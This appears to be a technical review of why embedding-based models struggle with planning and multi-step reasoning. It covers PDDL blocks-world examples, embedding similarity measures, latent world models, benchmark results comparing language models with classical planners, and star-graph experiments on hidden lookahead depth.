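# Limits of embedding-based models for planning and multi-step reasoning, and the representations proposed instead

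## What planning requires and what an embedding stores

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to one that meets a goal. For most of the field's history, people wrote down the situation, the actions and the goal as explicit facts and rules, and a search program found the plan. Many newer systems store some or all of this information as embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that a trained neural network assigns to a text, an image or a situation. Computers can compare two embeddings with very little computation, but nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean. People who build or evaluate planning systems need to know when an embedding is enough to plan with and when the system needs an explicit representation.

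### Planning with three blocks

Three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table, with C on top of A and B beside them. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Textbooks call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which the start and the goal look like this:

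```
(:init (handempty) (on C A) (clear C)
       (ontable A) (ontable B) (clear B))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

A block is "clear" when nothing is on it. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next, and here six facts describe it. PDDL treats any fact missing from the list as false, which Ewing and Greenwald (2026) call the closed-world assumption in *Planning with PDDL*. Three blocks allow nineteen facts (counting impossible ones such as A on A), so the six lines above also make the other thirteen false. The goal names only two facts and leaves the rest open.

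An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A PDDL domain file on the Chalmers University of Technology website defines four actions for a world like this: picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that meets the goal. The shortest plan here has six actions.

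| Step | Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C, A clear | C on A, C clear, hand empty |
| 2 | Put C down | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty | holding C |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | holding B | B on table, B clear, hand empty |
| 4 | Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, hand empty | holding B, C clear |
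| 5 | Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A | A on table, A clear, hand empty |
| 6 | Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B clear |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to place it. C has to move because it starts on A and must end up at the bottom.

The preconditions also help to find the plan. In a worked solution from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the planner adds "put C down" to the plan only because picking up B requires an empty hand.

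A subgoal is an intermediate state or condition to reach on the way to the goal. The obvious subgoals here are the two halves of the goal, but lecture notes from Cardiff University show that pursuing them one after the other works badly. If the planner first puts A on B, it must take A off again to move B. If it first puts B on C, it buries A under both. Either order takes ten actions instead of six. A better subgoal is the state after step 2, with all three blocks on the table.

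Explicit rules can be wrong. In Ewing and Greenwald's version of the domain, a block stays "clear" after the hand picks it up, which would allow a planner to stack a block on itself. But a reader can find the mistake in the rules and fix it by adding the missing effect to pick-up and unstack, the two actions that lift a block.

### What an embedding is and how training shapes it

OpenAI's documentation for its text encoders, *Vector embeddings*, describes an embedding as a list of floating-point numbers and the distance between two embeddings as a measure of their relatedness. Two common measures are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), so it ignores their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖, which does depend on their lengths. If all vectors have length one, then ‖x − y‖²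 = 2(1 − cos(x, y)), and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) uses this identity to prove that the two measures rank neighbours identically.

What "related" means depends on the training. Text encoders for search usually learn from pairs of a query and a relevant passage, set against irrelevant passages. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the common loss as

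−log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity score, q the query, p⁺ the relevant passage and τ a scaling constant, and the sum runs over all the candidate passages. The loss falls when the relevant pair scores higher than the others. If the irrelevant passages are all far off topic, the encoder gets little pressure to learn fine distinctions. And nothing in the loss refers to actions or to how many of them separate two situations.

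Cosine similarities between embeddings can even be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear models of the kind used in recommender systems, which predict a user's choices from the dot product of two embeddings. For one common training objective, stretching the axes of one set of embeddings and shrinking the other set to match changes the cosine similarities but not the predictions. One permitted scaling gives every item zero similarity to every other item. Bouhsine objects that the problem comes from using cosine on embeddings that were free to stretch, and that it disappears if training keeps every vector at length one. Steck and colleagues had already listed training on cosine similarity as a remedy. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to do no better.

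A well-trained similarity score can still be unsuitable for planning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a pair of long sentences about grant funding that differ by two harmless words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96 under SONAR, a sentence encoder. Negating one of them gives a higher similarity, 0.98. This is a single example, chosen to make the point, but negation matters for planning because whether step 4 can happen depends on whether C is clear.

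A latent world model is a network that predicts the embedding, or "latent", of the next observation, such as an image, from the embedding of the current one and an action. The main family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder trained only to make this prediction easy can succeed trivially by mapping every image to the same point. Designers usually prevent this collapse by adding a penalty or a second network, but according to Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, the resulting distances reflect how different two images look. A cup that has slid and a cup that has tipped over look similar, but only the slide is easy to undo. Hu instead trains the encoder to pick out, from a batch of candidates, a state that came later in the same recording, so that distance reflects which states lead to which.

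Training also determines what a latent leaves out. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot's position stayed easy to recover at every level, but its leg pose became harder to recover at the higher ones, because an encoder trained through its prediction errors keeps what it can predict and drops the rest. Dropping the pose helps when the goal is to reach a place, but it hurts when the goal is a particular pose. The higher levels dropped little when the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed at similar speeds, as in the object-handling tasks.

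### Three different uses of embeddings

Findings about embeddings in planning come from three kinds of system, and a limit found in one does not automatically hold in another.

The simplest state embedding is a frozen text embedding. Someone describes the state in words, an encoder that gets no further training turns the description into one vector, and the planner works with that vector. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, did this for nine planning domains, including a blocks world. With the encoder BGE-M3, the states before and after an action had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999, and listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding 1.13 times as far as an action did. Actions moved the embedding so little partly because each description also contained the problem and the goal, which never change. The information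 about the state hardly affected the raw distances between embeddings, but the embeddings still contained it, since a small network trained on top of them learned to pick the right next state on familiar problems.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for every token at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states, number in the thousands, whereas a text embedding is a single vector. Researchers who study hidden states ask how much planning can happen in a single pass through the network, before the model writes anything. In the blocks example, the model would have to answer "unstack C" at once, although the reason for that move, freeing A, only matters at step 5. Many papers call this hidden lookahead "latent planning". Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured it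 with path-finding puzzles in which the first move depends on nodes several steps away. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes another method, which trains linear classifiers to guess later words from hidden states. On ordinary text, the guesses were no better than word frequencies by eight tokens ahead in all three models, so signs of planning in a particular task are not a by-product of how transformers work in general.

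The latents of a world model represent camera images of a robot or a game. The planner predicts the latent that each candidate action would lead to and prefers actions whose predicted latent is closest to that of the goal image. This assumes that states close together in latent space are also close together in the world, and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that the assumption fails even on a simple task. A latent can also mislead the planner even when it contains the right information. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) explains that a separate network may accurately read an object's position from the latent even though that position contributes almost nothing to the distance the planner uses.

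### When a language model writes its steps down

A language model that reasons in text before answering also uses embeddings, but it does not have to store the plan in them. It writes out each step of this chain of thought and reads the text back before producing more. After step 2, it can write "all blocks on the table, hand empty" and work from that line. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) finds growing evidence that models use their own text as external memory in this way.

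The gain comes partly from more computation and partly from a lasting record. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists both, and adds that the text may be wrong and that later steps may not use it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that an outsider can check a visible trace, but the trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Steps are easy to check where rules exist. Any program with the table above can confirm that step 4 is legal after step 3, without knowing how the model produced them.

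Writing out reasoning also has a drawback because, according to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), each written word forces the model to commit to one option and discard alternatives its hidden state may have represented. Some systems therefore feed a hidden vector back into the model instead of a word, which adds steps that people can't read. Still, writing can help a lot. In Xu and colleagues' puzzles, no model got beyond eight steps of hidden lookahead, while models trained to write out their search solved puzzles needing twenty steps, the most the researchers tried.

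### The jobs of a planner

Testing a strong language model before building a planner around it can show whether the model already solves the task and how much of the work it can do without writing out intermediate steps. If the model is not enough on its own, the work splits into separate jobs, and embeddings may suit one and fail at another.

1. Record the state and predict what an action changes. Anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action is a transition model. Applying it step after step gives a rollout, a sequence of imagined states.
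2. Judge how close a state is to the goal. The number a planner tries to lower is the goal cost.
3. Pick subgoals, and make sure the planner can reach them.
4. Split a long task into parts. A task tree does this explicitly, down to actions that can be executed. A hierarchical task network (HTN) does it with written methods for each kind of task.
5. Search among alternatives. A classical planner searches for a plan from a PDDL description, and a validator executes a finished plan against the rules to see whether it is valid.
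6. Choose a strategy or a skill. Some systems give this to a strategy module, a separate component that decides what to aim for while a language model words or carries out the result.
7. Track progress while the plan runs, and notice when the world no longer matches it.

A system that pairs a learned model with an explicit structure for any of these jobs is a hybrid.

### Two positions

Some researchers think planning needs explicit structure. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) summarises the work behind this view, in which language models did substantially worse as planning problems grew more complex, and researchers responded by moving the planning or the search out of the model. Others expect better training and longer written reasoning to be enough. The best evidence for this so far is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira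 and Seipp, 2026), where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks and the strongest classical planner solved 234. Hu and Zhang and colleagues, who build world models, take a similar approach by changing how the encoder learns and still planning in its latent space.

The evidence for the two views overlaps less than it may seem. The model that beat the classical planners wrote out its reasoning, used far more computing resources than they did, and had the complete PDDL rules in its prompt. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every plan through a validator, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. The result therefore provides little evidence about planning with a single vector.

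Researchers also disagree about whether a learned world model is necessary. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others hold that real reasoning requires an internal model that can simulate what would happen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) counters that mathematics, logic and constraint puzzles run on explicit rules and need no such model. The three-block example is like these puzzles because its rules fit in a table. A robot viewing a kitchen through a camera has no such table, so some system must turn the image into facts before an explicit planner can help.

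## Testing whether a language model can already solve the planning task

Tests of whether a language model can already solve a planning task are easy to run badly. A model may do well on published problems because it saw them during training, and a plan can read sensibly even if it contains an illegal step.

### How to run a fair test

The test problems should be new and as large as those the system will face in use. To compare language models with classical planners, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains, using the size ranges of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Their tasks in Blocksworld, the general version of the three-block problem, have up to 477 blocks, while the most widely used older test has at most five.

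A test should include some tasks with no solution, because a system that always produces a plan will eventually produce one for an impossible request. Ten of the fifty tasks in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) have no solution, and the systems tested recognised this in under 10% of episodes on those tasks.

A validator, such as the VAL program that Corrêa and colleagues used, should check the plans. Recording where a failed plan first goes wrong, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did, is also useful because a plan with one illegal step needs a different repair from one that never comes near the goal.

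A strong classical planner should attempt the same tasks, because a language model's low score may only mean that the tasks are hard. The choice of planner affects the conclusion. On Corrêa's tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA (204), the usual baseline in studies of language models, but clearly fewer than Scorpion Maidu (234), a winner of the 2023 competition. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, ran planners from past competitions on modern computers and found steady progress over 28 years, so comparison with an old planner makes a language model look better than it is.

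Obfuscation tests whether a model works from the rules or relies on familiar words. The tester replaces every name, for example changing "stack" to "xk3v". A classical planner is unaffected because it never uses the meaning of a name. The idea goes back to a "mystery" domain by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) contains two disguised versions of Blocksworld, one with misleading words as names and one with random strings. A product whose actions have clear names may never expose the model to disguised ones, so for its builders a large drop in performance is mainly a warning about unfamiliar vocabulary.

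The last step is to measure the tokens, money and time used, starting with a plain prompt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that elaborate prompting strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

### Frontier models against competition winners

Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the PDDL rules, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Each domain has 45 tasks. Obfuscation does not change a classical planner's score.

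| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
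| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, obfuscated or not. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with obfuscated ones.

The scores of 245 and 234 are better described as about level, because with a single attempt per task a difference of eleven could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more in Blocksworld. Random names should not make a task easier, so these differences are probably chance.

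Results also differed widely between domains. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. They trailed in Sokoban, Miconic and Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Miconic, an elevator domain, is easy to solve, since picking up and dropping off the passengers one by one always works. But the longest Miconic plan LAMA found has 1,438 steps, and its longest plans for Rovers and Sokoban have 1,194 and 860. Length may therefore be part of the problem, although Blocksworld plans were about as long and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well there. Using whichever of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu was better in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, but that choice requires knowing these results in advance.

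Obfuscation hurt the weaker models far more. GPT-5 lost 26% of its solved tasks and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four domains. Recognising the disguised puzzles might explain some of its resilience, but cannot explain most of its score, because it lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in the others.

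The language models need much more computation than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks with ordinary names, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were obfuscated, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Jendrik Seipp, who ran the test with Corrêa and Pereira, concluded in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that a language model can now beat the best planners on several domains, but that using one as the planner is still rarely the best choice.

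### The case that language models cannot plan

Until 2024, the evidence suggested that language models could not reliably solve planning tasks. The main set of the standard test, *PlanBench* (2022), has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, but only 4.3% when misleading words replaced the names and 2% when random strings did. The benchmark's developers concluded that GPT-4 had relied on pattern matching in the ordinary version, because a model that reasoned could still have solved the problems after the names changed. Explaining the renaming in the prompt raised GPT-4's score only to 10%.

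Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and one of PlanBench's developers, argued from such results that language models cannot plan by themselves. In his view, they do "approximate retrieval", meaning they produce text that resembles their training data, and this is not enough to work out a new plan. Kambhampati and colleagues made this claim in the title of a 2024 position paper, adding that the models can still help when an external verifier checks their proposals.

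OpenAI's o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, complicated this view in September 2024. Within a week of its release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran the preview version on PlanBench for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings, where earlier models had scored around zero. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern for package delivery problems, with 94% solved under ordinary names and 52% under random ones. Valmeekam and colleagues now described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

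Valmeekam and colleagues still found serious weaknesses in o1-preview. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps. They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview identified only 27 of these as impossible and produced full plans for 54 others. Running it on 100 ordinary problems cost $42.12, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, and took about 40 seconds per problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

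Corrêa's results contradict the claim that language models can't solve such problems, since some of the models' plans have hundreds of steps. But the plans still aren't guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to run the validator on each one.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Reasoning models have also failed on problems that look much easier. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep walking in one direction. Even so, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on the longest corridors, which were up to 100 squares long.

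Counting seems to be the difficulty. The model receives the corridor as a drawing of # signs and spaces, and an answer with even one move too many or too few scores zero. If a model has a small probability p of miscounting at each square, it gets a corridor of ℓ squares right with a probability of about (1 − p)^ℓ. With p at 2%, that is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100.

Monti and colleagues then let GPT-5-mini write only the PDDL description of the corridor and had a classical planner solve it. The improvement was modest. The planner nearly always returned a valid plan, but often for a corridor of the wrong length. Explicit search can't correct a misread state, so anyone building a system that must read drawings, maps or screenshots should test that reading separately.

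*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the intermediate results a planner works out while making a plan. Its 1,040 questions cover 13 domains and come in eight kinds. One kind asks for every action that is possible now. At the start of the three-block problem there are two, unstacking C from A and picking up B. A model that lists only one of them, or adds a third, scores zero. The best of the 15 models, o1-preview, got 44% of these lists exactly right, and GPT-4o got 25%. With partial credit for overlapping lists, o1-preview would reach 57%. o1-preview did much better at predicting what one action changes (89%). The hardest kind of question asks for an action that can never become possible, such as stacking a block on itself, and no model got more than 13% of these right.

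### Model generation, written reasoning or the kind of question

Much of the gap between early and recent PlanBench scores comes from newer model generations. Corrêa and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, and successive GPT models solved 0, 20 and 205 tasks. But GPT-5 also writes out reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4.1 does not do by default, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of longer reasoning.

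Model generation alone can't explain the poor results on SokoBench or ACPBench Hard, because DeepSeek R1 appears in both of those studies and in Corrêa's, though perhaps in different revisions. It solved 157 of Corrêa's 360 tasks but listed the possible actions correctly in only 5% of cases on ACPBench Hard. Single-pass answering doesn't explain the SokoBench results either, since all three models tested there write out their reasoning.

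Limits on answer length probably account for part of the difference. Kokel and colleagues stopped most models after 1,000 tokens and the GPT-oss models after 4,000, and a reasoning model can use up its limit before it reaches an answer. GPT-oss-120B got none of the action lists right, while Mixtral 8x22B, an older model that doesn't reason at length, got 10% right. In SokoBench the limit was 32,768 tokens, and on long corridors the models often reached it while repeating the same step.

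Allowing more tokens doesn't remove the weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer open-weight models on the same 1,040 questions, allowing some of them up to 32,768 tokens. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B found the first illegal step of a faulty plan in 93% of cases and predicted an action's effects correctly in 76%. But it listed the possible actions correctly in 39%, and correctly named an action that can never become possible in 7%.

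Huang and colleagues analysed such scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version they preferred has two abilities, and the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where θ is an ability, b a difficulty, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Since the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with 0.95 on the first factor and 0.10 on the second answers about one question in ten correctly.

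The first ability is judging whether an action is legal and what it changes. The second is judging what can ever become true, and what must become true in every plan. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first but barely changed the second. The evidence for two abilities rather than one is moderate, since the two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly and the one-ability version predicted 84.7%.

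The form of the question matters even more. Huang and colleagues found that models were right 63% of the time on yes/no questions about whether an action could ever become possible, but 3% of the time when they had to name an action that couldn't. Guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right. IBM's *ACPBench* page reports the same pattern for GPT-oss-120B, which did decently on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but struggled with open ones. A test that offers candidate answers can therefore make a model look much more capable than it will be in use.

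A model can produce valid plans and still fail to list the possible actions, because a plan needs only one good action at each step. A search procedure needs the complete list, since a missing action may be the only way to the goal. Corrêa's test is the right one for someone who wants finished plans from the model, while ACPBench Hard is closer to the job when the model will supply possible actions to a search program. Neither Kokel and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so how it would do on ACPBench Hard is unknown.

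### Models released since mid-2026

PDDL tests have not covered the newest models. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters and left out proprietary systems, partly because of cost. The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used four older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In that study, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the systems acted step by step, and one illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Results varied more between models than between prompting strategies, which is a reason to try a better model before a more elaborate prompt.

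*MindTopo* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and other models on planning puzzles about topology, such as knots and enclosure, rather than on PDDL tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy puzzles and 18% of the hard ones, while people solved nearly all of the easy ones. Averaged over both levels, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 8%, GPT-5.6-Sol 20% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to the competition winners on PDDL tasks, solved 4%. A model's score on one kind of planning problem is a poor guide to its score on another, and results from a previous model generation go out of date quickly. Builders therefore need to run the test themselves, on their own tasks and with the model they intend to use.

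### What a correct plan does not show

Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model arrived at its plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. On the three-block problem, this method gives the shortest plan, which has six actions. A model that had learned only this method would write the same plan as a model that had compared several orders and seen why C must move first. Larger problems can distinguish the two models, because the method moves blocks that could have stayed where they were. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues divide the length of the shortest plan by the length of the model's plan, so unnecessary moves lower the score, whereas Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success.

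Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong. The gap was widest for questions about what an action changes, so a model can fail such a question even though its hidden states contain the information needed. But the model may not use that information when it plans.

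## Measuring how far a model can look ahead without writing steps down

A model can write a correct Blocksworld plan by following a rule of thumb, such as putting every block on the table first. To measure how far a model looks ahead, researchers need a puzzle in which rules of thumb do no better than guessing, and the model must answer immediately so that written steps can't help it. Most of them use the star graph puzzle.

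### The star-graph test

A star graph has a source node in the middle and several branches of equal length running out from it. The model gets the connections in random order, the source, and a target at the end of one branch. Its whole answer is the first node on that branch. This example has two branches of three nodes each:

```
connections: 8-2  7-3  9-4  1-8  3-9  7-1
source: 7    target: 4
```

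The source connects to 3 and 1. Working back from the target, 4, the path goes to 9, then 3, then the source, so the answer is 3. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps of hidden lookahead.

Nodes 3 and 1 look the same near the source, because each has one connection to the source and one leading away from it, and their branches are equally long. The numbers are random labels, so they don't help either. A model that picks a neighbour of the source at random is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. The test uses branches of at least three nodes, because with two the answer would be the target's only neighbour, which would make the task too easy.

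Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but asked models for the whole path. Language models normally learn to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, so they can find every node after the first by looking up one connection from the previous node. Their models learned this lookup and guessed the first node, the only one that required planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node, so the lookup doesn't help.

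Because guessing works better with fewer branches, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b)

where b is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

### How far models got

Xu and colleagues trained each model except GPT-5.4 on graphs of a single depth, with only the correct answer to learn from. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so they tested it through prompting, with instructions alone and with three solved examples in the prompt. They switched off its reasoning for both tests.

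| Model | Preparation | Deepest lookahead above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

These depths are generous because a model gets credit for a depth if it beats chance for any one of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). Qwen3-32B beat chance at five steps only on graphs with four and five branches. GPT-5.4 with examples had an average skill of 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so it was already well short of reliable at seven.

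The number of nodes doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes, which have 31 nodes, but not graphs with two branches of six, which have 13. Adding layers didn't help the small transformer, which still stopped at three steps with 16 or 32 layers.

The results for the largest models are the least certain. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs per setting, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 for the Qwen models, and GPT-5.4 might get further with fine-tuning. Newer models may also do better without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that the ability to reason without writing steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

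A model with a lookahead limit of seven steps can still write longer plans. Many long plans repeat a pattern that needs little lookahead, and the valid plans with hundreds of steps came from models that wrote out their reasoning. The limit matters when a model must choose the next action without writing out its reasoning and the right choice depends on something many steps away.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

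The small transformer and the fine-tuned language models learned in two stages. First they learned to name some neighbour of the source, which brought their accuracy to chance. Then their accuracy either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed at chance. In the small transformer's failed runs, the model memorised the training graphs. Training gives no credit for partial progress, because a model that correctly traces two steps of a five-step path back from the target still has to guess.

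Carrying out a strategy is easier for a language model than finding one. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but a model that had learned at five steps could still beat chance at eight. Most mistakes at greater depths followed a pattern. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B gave a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, as if it had started tracing back from the target and stopped too soon.

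Teaching the strategy explicitly removes most of the difficulty. When the training answers listed every node from the target back to the source, the Qwen models converged within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect at twenty steps. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer on these written traces, removing the nodes one at a time until only the answer remained. The model could then do six steps in a single pass, twice as many as it had learned without the traces. This worked only with two branches; with three or more, the model still got no further than three steps.

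Training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs can have a similar effect. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with only six layers and a width of 16 on 883 million examples, whose required lookahead was spread evenly up to twenty steps. It solved new graphs almost perfectly, and Xu and colleagues summarise the result as a lookahead of at least fifteen steps. The model learns the basic operation from the short graphs and only has to repeat it more times for longer ones. But a model trained on lookaheads of at most twelve steps extended its strategy only to thirteen and fourteen.

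Saparov and colleagues also worked out what the trained model computes. For each node, the model keeps a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 reaches node 3 and node 3 reaches node 5, the next layer can record that node 1 reaches node 5. The sets can double in size at each layer, so a few layers can cover a long path.

Even with the mixture, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew and the model's size stayed fixed. Larger models didn't learn the larger graphs more easily. Letting the model write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then backs up, didn't solve the problem either. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' result with twenty written steps, probably because tracing a star graph backwards never involves a choice, while a depth-first search has to keep track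 of where it has been and decide when to turn back.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the original whole-path version learnable with several small changes to the training: hiding some of the earlier answer nodes, mixing graphs of different lengths, sometimes asking for a node partway along a branch, and using branching trees. All of these changes give the model easier versions of the same task, and none worked well on larger graphs.

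Frydenlund doubts that the puzzle measures planning at all. In one experiment, the model first had to write down the first and last node of every branch as pairs. It learned to list the first nodes but usually could not match them with the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. Matching them requires only following connections, not deciding where to go. Frydenlund concludes that rebuilding a path from shuffled connections is the hard part, and advises against using graph puzzles as a substitute for search problems in natural data. Xu and colleagues accept that real tasks often contain cues that a star graph lacks. The depths they report are therefore best read as results for problems without such cues, and a model may do better on a task with informative names or visible progress.

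### What the layers could do in principle

The small transformer's three steps are far below what eight layers could compute. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for every k ≥ 3 there is a transformer with k layers that looks

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. Their transformer performs a depth-first search and writes down each node it visits. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour is close enough to the target, and it goes there if so.

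The formula comes from what each layer does. The first layer records the connections, and the second gives each node a list of its direct neighbours, a radius of one step. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius, using the same kind of merging that Saparov and colleagues found in their trained model. The last layer chooses the move. The formula adds 1 for the step from the current node to its neighbour.

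| Layers | Doubling layers | Steps of lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 33 |

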